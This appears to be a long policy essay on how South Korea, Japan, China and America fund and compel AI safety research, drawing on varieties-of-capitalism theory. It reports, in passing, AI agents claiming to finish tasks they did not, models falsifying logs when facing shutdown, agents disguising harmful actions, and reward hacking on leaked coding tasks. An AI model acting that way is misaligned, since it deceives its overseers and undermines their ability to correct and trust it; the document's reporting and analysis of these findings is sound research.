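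The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026 and published a list of the models and the kinds of test, without the results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) describes its first detailed report, which came out in June 2026 from a joint project with Singapore's institute on whether AI agents leak sensitive data. The testers found that an agent could be good at its task and still handle data badly, and that some agents reported finishing a job without running the tools it needed. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would publish future results in full where possible unless the company refused.

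That leaves companies with a veto, and the institute has little leverage over foreign ones. The ministry reached an agreement with Google DeepMind in April. In June the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to share testing methods, and the ministry signed one with Anthropic that covers attacks on AI agents in controlled tests. All of these depend on goodwill, as Britain's arrangements do.

A member of parliament found that South Korea's institute had only six technical evaluators to do the testing, compared with 34 in the United States (이데일리, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, 2026). The institute also has a smaller budget and less computing power than its American, British and Japanese counterparts.

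Hiring more will not be easy. The ministry recently tried to recruit 26 AI specialists for a different job, building public services. It picked 11, four dropped out, and it expects to appoint seven. 서 (2026), who obtained these figures, reports in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* that the normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won (about 75,000 dollars), while AI staff at large Korean companies can earn twice that with bonuses. A safety institute has to recruit in the same market to find people who can judge a developer's experiments.

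The budget suggests that the government gives AI development priority over safety. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports that the ministry's plans for 2027 allocate 6.149 trillion won to models, computing and data and 27.4 billion to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The safety figure includes work on deepfakes and AI ethics, so research on controlling advanced models gets only part of it.

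The ratio probably exaggerates the neglect. Chips are expensive and testers are relatively cheap, so no sensible budget would split the money evenly. The safety budget grew by 36 per cent in a year, but spending on models and infrastructure grew by 116 per cent. A government trying to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign models, which keep improving, will always find another use for its money. Lee Ju-hee, the ruling-party politician who obtained the figures, asked ministers whether they were pressing only the accelerator. The ministry promised a set of safety measures for December, as 이데일리 reported in *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

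### Ministries and company groups in Japan

Johnson based the idea of the developmental state on Japan. In the 1950s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) controlled foreign currency, so a company could not import machinery or license a foreign patent without MITI's approval. Its officials also gave "administrative guidance", advice with no legal force. Companies usually followed this advice because the same officials would decide on their next permit.

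Hall and Soskice classed Japan as a coordinated economy because they focused on its companies. Many large Japanese firms belonged to groups, often called *keiretsu*, that spanned several industries. Members held shares in one another, borrowed from the same main bank and shared technology. German carmakers share research and training with one another, while a Japanese carmaker was more likely to share them with the suppliers and electronics firms in its own group.

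The two classifications are compatible. Companies shared knowledge easily within a group and much less easily between groups, and a ministry could bring rival groups together when a problem was too big for any one of them. MITI did this for memory chips from 1976 to 1980, when Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined a project that cost about 70 billion yen. The government paid around 40 per cent. The companies set up a joint laboratory for problems they all had, such as how to draw finer circuits on silicon, and did the research closest to their own products separately. AI developers could divide safety research in the same way, with a shared laboratory for testing methods and separate work on their own models.

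MITI's power had limits even at its height. In the early 1960s it wanted to reduce the number of carmakers, but parliament never passed the bill the ministry needed, and Honda began making cars anyway. Japan then lifted its controls on trade and foreign exchange in stages, and its large companies learned to raise money without official help. By the time AI arrived, the permits that had given the ministry's advice its force were mostly gone.

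### A law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, still relies on advice. It set up a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and tells companies to try to cooperate with government policy. Officials may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The Act has no fines and no safety duties for large models. In January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images, the Cabinet Office asked the social network X to improve its safeguards. Other governments were also pressing the company then, so it is hard to tell what Japan's request achieved.

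A law without penalties might persuade Japanese companies that deal with the government often and care about its good opinion to cooperate on safety research. Companies are also more likely to talk to officials who cannot punish them, which Hall and Soskice would count as an advantage. But a foreign developer that refused to share a worrying test result would risk very little.

Japan's AI safety institute opened in February 2024 at an agency of the industry ministry. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group it with the British and American institutes as a technical body with no regulatory powers, and describe its funding as unclear. It has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find weaknesses. By September 2026 Japan was adding specialists and computing power for this work, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는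 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026).

Japan's most distinctive contribution comes from the National Institute of Informatics, a public research body in Tokyo. Since 2023 it has led LLM-jp, an open group of researchers from universities and companies who build language models together. In 2024 the institute used education ministry money to open a centre for research on making such models transparent and reliable. LLM-jp released a model with 172 billion weights that year, along with its training data.

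Companies such as Meta release weights but not training data. With the data, a researcher who finds a model repeating a false medical claim can search for the documents the claim came from, train a small model without them, and see whether the error disappears. The full-size model was well behind the frontier at release, so studying it cannot show how the most capable systems behave. But it is more than 20 times the size of the 8-billion-weight analogs that Upadhyay and colleagues priced, and no one had to force a company to supply it.

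Japan is increasing public funding for domestic AI models. The industry ministry has paid for computing time for Japanese developers since 2024, and at the end of 2025 newspapers reported a plan for about 1 trillion yen of support over five years for a large domestic model. If the plan goes ahead, the ministry will have support it can withhold from developers for the first time in decades.

### When the patron is also the judge

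Japan has already seen the danger of one ministry both promoting and policing an industry. Its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. By 2006 the agency and TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. The agency left TEPCO to deal with the risk and did not make sure that it had. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that waves of more than 15 metres might reach the plant, whose defences allowed for about 6. It gave the agency that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan then set up a new regulator outside the industry ministry and barred its staff from moving back to ministries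 that promote nuclear power.

Korea's science ministry is in a similar position with AI. It runs the contest, will hold shares through the frontier programme, enforces the AI Basic Act and oversees the laboratory that houses the safety institute. If the six testers found that the winning model gave real help with hacking, they would be reporting a failure of their own ministry's biggest project. People in the industry told 이 that the institute had kept its results private partly because publishing them would have shown how far Korean models, including the contest's, lagged behind foreign ones. They were guessing at the institute's motives, and it may have been respecting companies' wishes, but an independent institute would not have faced the suspicion.

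A regulator outside the ministry would be weaker, however. The ministry's officials see the teams' work every few months and control their chips, so they know more and can do more than an outside regulator with a 30-million-won fine. Evans's argument for close ties between officials and industry applies here, as does his condition that the officials be honest.

It may be enough for the ministry to fund the teams and let someone else judge them. It already did this for part of the contest, when it had a foreign company, Artificial Analysis, score the models. Artificial Analysis had no stake in which Korean team won, much as foreign buyers had no stake in Park's export targets. The ministry could also have a foreign safety institute test the finalists, and promise in advance to cut the supply of chips to any team that failed. It would have to accept some embarrassing results and let foreigners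 examine models that it wants for national independence.

Singapore might supply such a judge, because it has no frontier developer for its testers to protect. In 2022 it put the equivalent of 37 million dollars into a Digital Trust Centre, which it named as its AI safety institute two years later, though Araujo and colleagues could not establish the centre's current funding. Singapore also has a growing private testing industry. One company, AIDX, has about 10,000 test cases, and its founder told 정 (2026), in *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*, that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service. Most of this work checks products that companies are about to sell, which suits a small state with many banks and few AI laboratories. It does not require access to a developer's secret weights, but it adds little to knowledge of how to control the largest models.

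## China: party direction, local money and private laboratories

South Korea's science ministry can take chips away from three teams, but China's government has many more ways to influence AI developers. It decides which chatbots the public may use, holds shares in AI companies and backs a laboratory that trains its own large models. Private companies still build most of China's best models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems whose weights anyone can download. Yet no published Chinese rule plainly requires any of these companies to research how to keep its models under control.

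### One party, many cities

Hall and Soskice classified only OECD countries, so they left out China, which fits none of the three types well. Chinese AI companies poach engineers, raise venture capital and undercut one another's prices, as firms in a liberal market economy do. The state steers credit and subsidies to chosen industries, as the Korean state did, but in China dozens of local governments do this at once and often back rival firms.

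Andreas Nölke and three co-authors, who compared China with Brazil, India and South Africa, describe its economy as state-permeated capitalism, in which officials and company heads cooperate at every level of government, mostly through personal ties and loyalty. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai prefer the term party-state capitalism. They argue that under Xi Jinping the Communist Party has put its own security ahead of growth and has reached into private firms through party committees and small state shareholdings. Other writers on Chinese AI use the labels "frugal innovation" or "self-reliance", which Yu (2026) discusses in *China's Approach to AI* alongside a newer label, "managed pluralism".

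The party's interest in its own security affects what the state asks for. Park's government wanted exports from Korean firms, but a party worried about its hold on power will first want to control what a chatbot tells people about politics.

Cities and provinces account for about 85 per cent of China's public spending, and they compete for companies. In 2020 Hefei, a provincial capital, put 7 billion yuan (about 1 billion dollars) into the struggling electric carmaker NIO, which then based its Chinese operations there. In March 2025 the Beijing developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, raised 1 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. Unlike a Korean shipbuilder in the 1970s, which had one government to please, Zhipu could choose among several, so any one of them would have found it hard to insist on unwelcome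 conditions.

### The state as investor, regulator and customer

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute the many accounts of Chinese AI that describe a government simply giving orders. They examine separately what the state does as an investor, a regulator and a buyer. They draw on company constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents, and academic and press reports, with case studies of firms such as Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

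As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake and influences big decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders run the company. As a buyer, it limits what firms may do with government data, so they often train on public, synthetic or privately held data instead. Its role as a regulator is the most directly relevant to safety research. The central government sets goals, and local governments get companies to follow them mainly with subsidies, tax breaks and grants rather than commands. Companies also help to shape the rules.

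Cheng and Lim did not try to measure outcomes, and they warn that public documents do not show every channel of state influence. For example, a company's constitution lists the state's board seats but not officials' phone calls to its founder. Most of the companies they name are older technology groups, while newer ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot build many of the models that now compete with American ones.

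The state is also moving closer to the newer companies, according to observers at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a company that the Chinese state partly owns.

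A city that subsidizes a laboratory could ask for safety research in return. But Alvin Graylin, one of the Asia Society's observers, says China's regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor who paid for a study of deception in AI models could perhaps count it as innovation, but the study would create very few jobs, and if it delayed a product, the city would lose tax revenue.

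### Where safety research gets its money

Nobody has published a total for what China spends on AI safety research. The best available measure is a count of research papers kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month by Chinese researchers on the safety of frontier AI over the previous half-year. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's 2026 edition counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Over the same two years, the number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28.

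These counts come from single months and are compared with a six-month average, and Chinese universities reward staff for publishing, so funding may have grown more slowly than the number of papers. Still, output has nearly quadrupled, and the work has some source of funding.

That is mostly the state, through universities, which house 20 of the 28 groups. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, supports related work such as a programme on AI whose decisions people can interpret. When that programme began, it offered about 3 million yuan (a little over 400,000 dollars) for each of its larger projects. That pays for students and small experiments, but not for training a large model.

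Chinese academics benefit because most of the country's leading developers publish their models' weights. Some of the resulting work examines dangers that also worry Western researchers. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a study in which a Beijing university and the phone company China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that an agent could finish only by doing something harmful. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time, and some falsified logs when faced with possible shutdown. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing.

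The largest contributor is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that co-authored about one in ten of the papers Concordia counted. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used system for testing other developers' models. Paul Triolo, who also wrote for the Asia Society, calls the laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator. He also points out that it is a developer and a commercial operation, so it would be judging its competitors. There is little public evidence that it can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

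The industry ministry's research body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and writes standards. It also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 that Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association's leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association has limited resources of its own, so its members do most of the work with their own staff.

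Charities pay for much of the independent research in America but little of it in China. Chinese social organisations received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research of all kinds. How much reached AI safety is unknown, but the writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, says independent researchers have "basically no money". Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account.

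CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. The number is a guess based on conversations with staff, and CMLKevin and Sun have some reason to stress the shortage because they run a safety community in China and are looking for funding. They give a more convincing example of what gets missed. Developers often train a model to write code by setting it tasks and rewarding correct answers. If the answer is in the project's stored history, the model can copy it, and may learn more generally that cheating is rewarded. CMLKevin and Sun say that two-thirds of the training tasks Xiaomi published for one of its models leaked information in this way. Fixing the tasks would make the product better as well as safer, but project leaders prefer to put senior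 researchers on new abilities and consider any delay too expensive.

### What the rules demand

Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 748 services by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. Each application includes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages covering where the training data came from, how the model did on content tests and what the company would do in an emergency. A company that fails or skips registration can be fined, suspended or removed from app stores.

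A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national one, sets out the content tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and invasion of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. Korea's ministry would need the same two-sided test to score the safety of its national models, and China already applies it to hundreds of services.

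Almost all of the testing that China requires concerns content. Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control was a central goal of China's first three sets of rules on algorithms and AI. A regulator could add questions about nerve agents to the bank of test questions, but the results would reveal little about a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing such questions. The registration rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover dangerous tests inside a laboratory.

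The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raises fines and adds an article on AI that promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the article adds no new legal requirements. The article does not specifically target content or dangerous capabilities.

The scope of China's national standards is beginning to widen. TC260, the committee that writes them, set up a working group on AI safety in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as the group's chair, with deputies from CAICT, the police ministry's research arm and two state cybersecurity bodies. People from state bodies hold all the senior posts, whereas German standards committees get most of their experts from companies. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier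 risks in advance".

The committee's report on AI agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them within a year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Standards on those last two subjects would require tests that researchers have barely begun to design, so the committee may face the same problem as its European counterpart, which missed a deadline while waiting for the research.

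In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics review, the Chinese rules that come closest to regulating research itself. Universities, institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. Institutions may hire a service centre to do the review, but the same centre may not do both reviews of one project.

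The committee acts before a project begins, so it could in principle require a safety experiment for approval. Whether any committee will do so depends on people the company itself may appoint. China's general rules on research ethics, from 2023, indicate what officials have usually considered high-risk. They list systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous ones used where people could get hurt. CAICT plans to write standards for the new reviews and may open its own service centre, where it would sell reviews under rules it had helped to write.

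| Lever | Main target | What a developer must do | Is research required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public services | Content | Test the model on a question bank and file a long report | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Network security, with a general article on AI | Nothing new for AI | No |
| National standards | Content so far, with AI agents next | Run and record agreed tests | No |
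| Ethics review | Research projects of all kinds | Get a committee's approval before starting | Only if the committee asks for it |
| Company commitments | Ordinary security and some dangerous abilities | Keep its promises | Promised, with no penalty |

China has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts of one, most recently a 13-page text from Nanjing University. Articles in state media argued in April that it was too early to pass a law. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the drafts, argues in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* that the government has switched to adding AI rules to existing laws.

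### Compliance, and some things beyond it

Graylin left Shanghai with the impression that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research subject. They follow the government's rules, which are mostly about content and which they already find burdensome. Several people told him that American limits on chip exports make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing.

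The people who made this complaint want the limits lifted, and Graylin does not name them. A shortage of chips plausibly limits safety work. But most testing involves running a finished model, and Triolo expects Chinese developers to move this work onto domestic chips first. Safety teams also face shortages of computing power at companies with far more chips, as OpenAI's did after the company promised it a fifth of its computing power. In the racing model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, extra resources make catastrophe more likely once there are many competitors, and China has at least seven. More chips would probably lead to more safety tests and also to stronger models that need testing.

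The companies' publication record supports Graylin's account. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests without publishing them, and counting every release gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. Even so, an outside researcher trying to improve on these companies' tests would have very little to start from.

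State-backed bodies and non-profits have published more. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Concordia's head, Brian Tse, describes it as the first comprehensive one in China. An accompanying report in 2025 sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-copying. It put no model in a red zone, but most could not be ruled out of the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

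That result is already out of date. Concordia AI now runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. This fits economic theory, since a company can show customers that its chatbot refuses to help criminals, but few customers ask whether it would resist being shut down.

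CAICT's assessments show how officials get companies to take part. In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek, and found high risks. Ding reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance of China and keeps most results anonymous. Like Britain's and Korea's institutes, it probably does this to keep companies taking part.

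The alliance also coordinated the companies' own promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for serious threats, disclose the models' limits and pursue research on frontier safety. According to China Daily, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, mentioned these commitments. Thirteen firms later made similar promises about AI agents.

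The alliance resembles a German business association, and on paper it has got its members to promise research. But several government bodies guided its creation and CAICT provides its secretariat, so it answers to the government as much as to its members. Stewart Wood argued that firms confide in an association because it belongs to them. Chinese firms have less reason to believe that what they tell the alliance will stay within it. The SemiAnalysis count, which runs to almost two years after the signing, suggests that the promise to disclose has had little effect.

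Some companies have done more than the rules require. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because hackers might use them. The model was nearly as good at hacking as the best American ones, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Z.ai claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software. By October ByteDance, which created TikTok, had a new safety department. Both companies have customers to reassure, and the delay probably did Z.ai little harm, but it gave defenders time to repair their systems, which matters a great deal with open weights.

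### Why nobody has ordered the research

One explanation is that too many agencies share the job. The internet regulator registers services. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains to American negotiators that the industry ministry handles applications and standards, while the foreign ministry handles international talks. Other bodies control science funding, economic planning and policing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". No single agency clearly has the job of ordering research on deception in frontier models, judging the results and punishing evasion.

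Divided authority may slow a rule on frontier research, but Chinese agencies can act together when they want to. Ten bodies jointly issued the ethics measures. The same month, the internet regulator and four other bodies issued rules on AI companions that ban "virtual partners" for children and require parents' consent for users under 14.

Officials may also know too little about what companies could find out. Hall and Soskice would expect this, since Chinese firms have good reason to be careful with a state that can suspend their products. The state's minority shareholdings do not let it see failed experiments, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has no known power to see models before release. But Chinese officials are better informed than most. They can have any open model examined, including its weights, and they can consult a state-backed laboratory whose staff train large models. The American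 Commerce Department had nothing like this when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Chinese officials mainly lack information about unreleased models and how companies train them. They could ask for this as a condition of registration but have not.

The government's priorities explain more. Many officials appear to doubt that they could lose control of AI at all. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that if a system misbehaved in Beijing, the answer might be to pull the plug, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state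 began work in July 2026 on a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at data leaks and false answers. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix both problems.

The speed of the content rules is the best evidence for this explanation. China had binding rules for chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release and added numerical pass marks soon after. If it could do that for political speech, it could have set at least a crude requirement for frontier AI safety. Officials may be demanding safety research in private without outsiders knowing.

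The priorities may now be changing. In July Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI could escape control, his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, though DigiChina's *Forum* casts doubt on whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. In September the internet regulator flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and TC260 published a new version of its safety framework. The same month, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering". These positions are compatible, since a government can want AI under control and still refuse to slow its development. If the concern is serious, it should show up in the registration rules, through which the regulator could require every company that wants Chinese users to provide evidence about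 hacking, weapons and loss of control.

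## Does the kind of economy explain who holds the levers?

China's government has more levers over AI developers than any other, but no published rule uses them to order research on controlling frontier models. The American government has fewer, yet in June 2026 it cut off Anthropic's best product and so got the company to promise computing power for government research. This is probably the opposite of what one would expect from knowing only that China steers its industries and America mostly leaves firms alone.

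The argument that the kind of economy explains who can require safety research has four steps:

1. Countries differ, and go on differing for decades, in how firms coordinate with one another and with the state.
2. These differences settle who pays for AI safety research and who understands it.
3. Only someone with both information about the research and a sanction can require it.
4. So the kind of economy settles who can require it.

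No study seems to have tested the whole argument. Scholars have often tested whether the differences between countries are real and lasting, but with data on patents and exports, not AI. The other steps have to be checked against what governments have done about AI since 2023.

### Patents and exports

Hall and Soskice supported their theory with patents from Germany and the United States. In *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, Taylor (2004) tested it with European and American patent data from 1963 to 1999. The predictions failed, and Taylor found that the earlier evidence depended heavily on counting the United States, an outlier, among the liberal economies. Most of the leading Western AI developers are also American, so anyone who links liberal economies with frontier AI is relying largely on the same outlier.

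In *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009) compared countries industry by industry, using several measures of radical innovation. They concluded that liberal market economies do not innovate more radically as a general rule, but do in a substantial number of industries and on one important dimension of radicalness. Akkermans and colleagues (2007) had rejected the theory outright in a working paper with the same title.

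These studies may have disagreed because they measured different things. Meelen, Herrmann and Faber (2017), in *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies*, therefore tested exports, patents and radical innovation separately for 15 countries between 1991 and 2007. They covered five high-tech industries, such as drugs and computers, and five "medium-high-tech" ones, such as cars and machinery. For each industry, they divided its share of a country's exports by its share of all the countries' exports. If cars made up 20 per cent of one country's exports and 10 per cent of all the countries' exports, that country scored 2. They then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, which turns a 2 into 0.33. They scored patent applications the same way. For radical innovation, they counted how many of a country's patents were among the 10 per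 cent that later patents cited most.

Patent applications matched the theory. Coordinated economies with stable institutions specialised less than liberal ones in high-tech industries and more in medium-high-tech ones, even after Meelen and colleagues allowed for the United States as a special case. Exports matched only partly. In the 1990s the liberal economies scored about 0.16 higher on high-tech exports, but the gap could have been chance, and it vanished once the United States had its own term in the equation. The results for radical innovation barely matched, and some were the opposite of what the theory predicted.

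One reason is that most patents in every industry are for small improvements. Meelen and colleagues cite work by Castaldi and Los, who classed only 5.75 per cent of biotechnology patents as radical, compared with 2.76 per cent of those for engines and their parts.

In AI safety, the part of the theory that held up in tests fits Germany's concentration on cars and factories. But the tests give little reason to expect a liberal economy to make exploratory safety research flourish.

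### Do countries stay in their groups?

Hall and Soskice called ten economies coordinated. Meelen and colleagues put four of them, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, in a separate group because these countries had loosened their labour and financial rules since the 1990s. On most measures the four fell between the liberal economies and the other coordinated ones. This supports the idea that institutions shape what firms do, but it weakens the idea that a country's institutions don't change.

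Bartha (2024), in *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020*, found even more movement, with about half of 34 countries changing groups in ten years. Bartha used 24 indicators to score each country from 1 to 7 on its future prospects, its position in the world economy and its current well-being. Countries with the same pattern of high scores (4 or more) and low scores formed a group. In 2010 the United States was in the same group as Germany. By 2020 it had joined Britain, Australia and Luxembourg, because its score for future prospects had slipped from 4.1 to 3.9.

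A drop that small hardly changes what kind of economy a country has. Bartha's indicators also include renewable energy and the age of the population, which have little to do with how firms coordinate. Bartha argues in the introduction that a country is unlikely to switch models within a decade or two, so the cut-off at 4 probably accounts for much of the movement.

The choice of indicators matters just as much. Bartha's 2020 analysis puts Germany, Britain and France in three different groups, with France alongside South Korea, Austria and Estonia. A 2016 analysis of EU members by Beáta Farkas, which Bartha cites, put Germany, Britain and France in the same group. If Farkas is right, the kind of economy cannot explain why Britain funds safety research through open calls for proposals and Germany through industry consortia. Soskice himself revised the scheme in a 2022 work that Bartha describes,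 taking the United States out of the liberal group because of its unique role in disruptive innovation. That is a reasonable response to Taylor, but it leaves the country with the most important AI developers with no other country in its group to compare it with.

### America's hidden industrial policy

The United States may also be less of a liberal market economy than it looks. In *Swimming Against the Current*, Block (2008) argued that Washington had built a "hidden developmental state". While politicians praised free markets, federal agencies greatly expanded their capacity to help companies turn research into products, and party politics kept these programmes out of public debate. In *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State*, Block, Keller and Negoita (2024) found that the programmes had multiplied and received considerable new funding under President Biden, but most voters still did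 not know about them.

In *The Entrepreneurial State*, the economist Mariana Mazzucato makes the bolder claim that private firms are willing to invest only after the state has made the risky early investments, and that government money paid for the technologies that make the iPhone "smart". AI fits this account fairly well. According to Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, the federal government paid for most American research on AI and related fields until recently. DARPA set up an office in 1962 that turned AI from scattered small projects into a large field. When companies gave up on subjects such as speech recognition because products seemed too far off, federal money kept the work going.

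But a government can pay for research without directing it. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, published by a libertarian think tank, argues that Mazzucato never shows that officials intended the results she credits to them. The internet grew out of defence spending, but the money went to competing universities, the armed forces did not try to control the projects tightly, and nobody in government was trying to create online shopping. Mingardi takes this as evidence against industrial policy. It also means that evidence of public funding alone cannot show that a government could have ordered a particular piece of research.

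In at least one case, a funder changed the direction of AI research. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which stopped the armed forces from paying for research without a military use. In the mid-1970s, DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, pressed researchers for results that looked close to an application. Glickman writes that these pressures and similar ones from the Nixon administration "decimated" long-term and speculative work. The federal government had this influence because it paid for most AI research, and it steered researchers away from the slow, exploratory work that AI safety now needs.

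That power faded as companies found other customers. By the late 1970s civilians were buying far more computer chips than the armed forces, and the Pentagon later had to rely on products that companies designed for the civilian market. The same has happened in AI. A defence contract worth up to 200 million dollars gives officials little say over a company that can sell 81 billion dollars of shares in a day. Block and Mazzucato correct the picture of America as a purely liberal economy, but the state they describe no longer provides enough of the money to set the research agenda.

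### Who pays and who knows

Hall and Soskice put Britain and the United States in the same group, so comparing the two is the best test of whether the kind of economy determines who pays for safety research. Developers and donors pay for most of it in the United States, while in Britain the government is the main funder outside the companies. Google DeepMind may spend more on safety in London than the government does, but it publishes no figure. The difference between the countries probably comes from where the developers' owners and the big technology fortunes are, which the theory doesn't cover.

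The theory does better at predicting how governments hand out money. Britain's open competitions, Germany's industry consortia and South Korea's contest for chips are roughly what one would expect from each country's kind of economy. France fits less well, because it ended up with a consortium much like Germany's without relying on associations.

A country's kind of economy does not explain who has knowledge of frontier models, because that knowledge stays with the developers and most countries have no such developers. Hall and Soskice described firms that deal with the banks, unions and associations of their own country. But officials in Germany, Japan, Canada and Singapore all need the same information from the same few foreign companies, so the differences between their countries' institutions matter much less.

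The theory might explain why AI developers are where they are, but so could the size of the American market and its supply of capital and chips. Hall and Soskice expected software to do best in liberal economies, and Stanford University's AI Index counted 61 notable models from the United States in 2023, against 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand are also liberal economies, but they have no independently owned frontier developer between them, while China now has at least seven developers with highly capable systems.

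### Information and a sanction

The argument also lacks an account of where sanctions come from. It holds that the kind of economy determines who pays for safety research and who understands it, but that requiring research also takes a sanction. Most sanctions come from statutes, or from control of a market that a company wants to sell in. The argument is complete only where the funding is itself the sanction, as with the chips that Korea's science ministry lends to its three teams.

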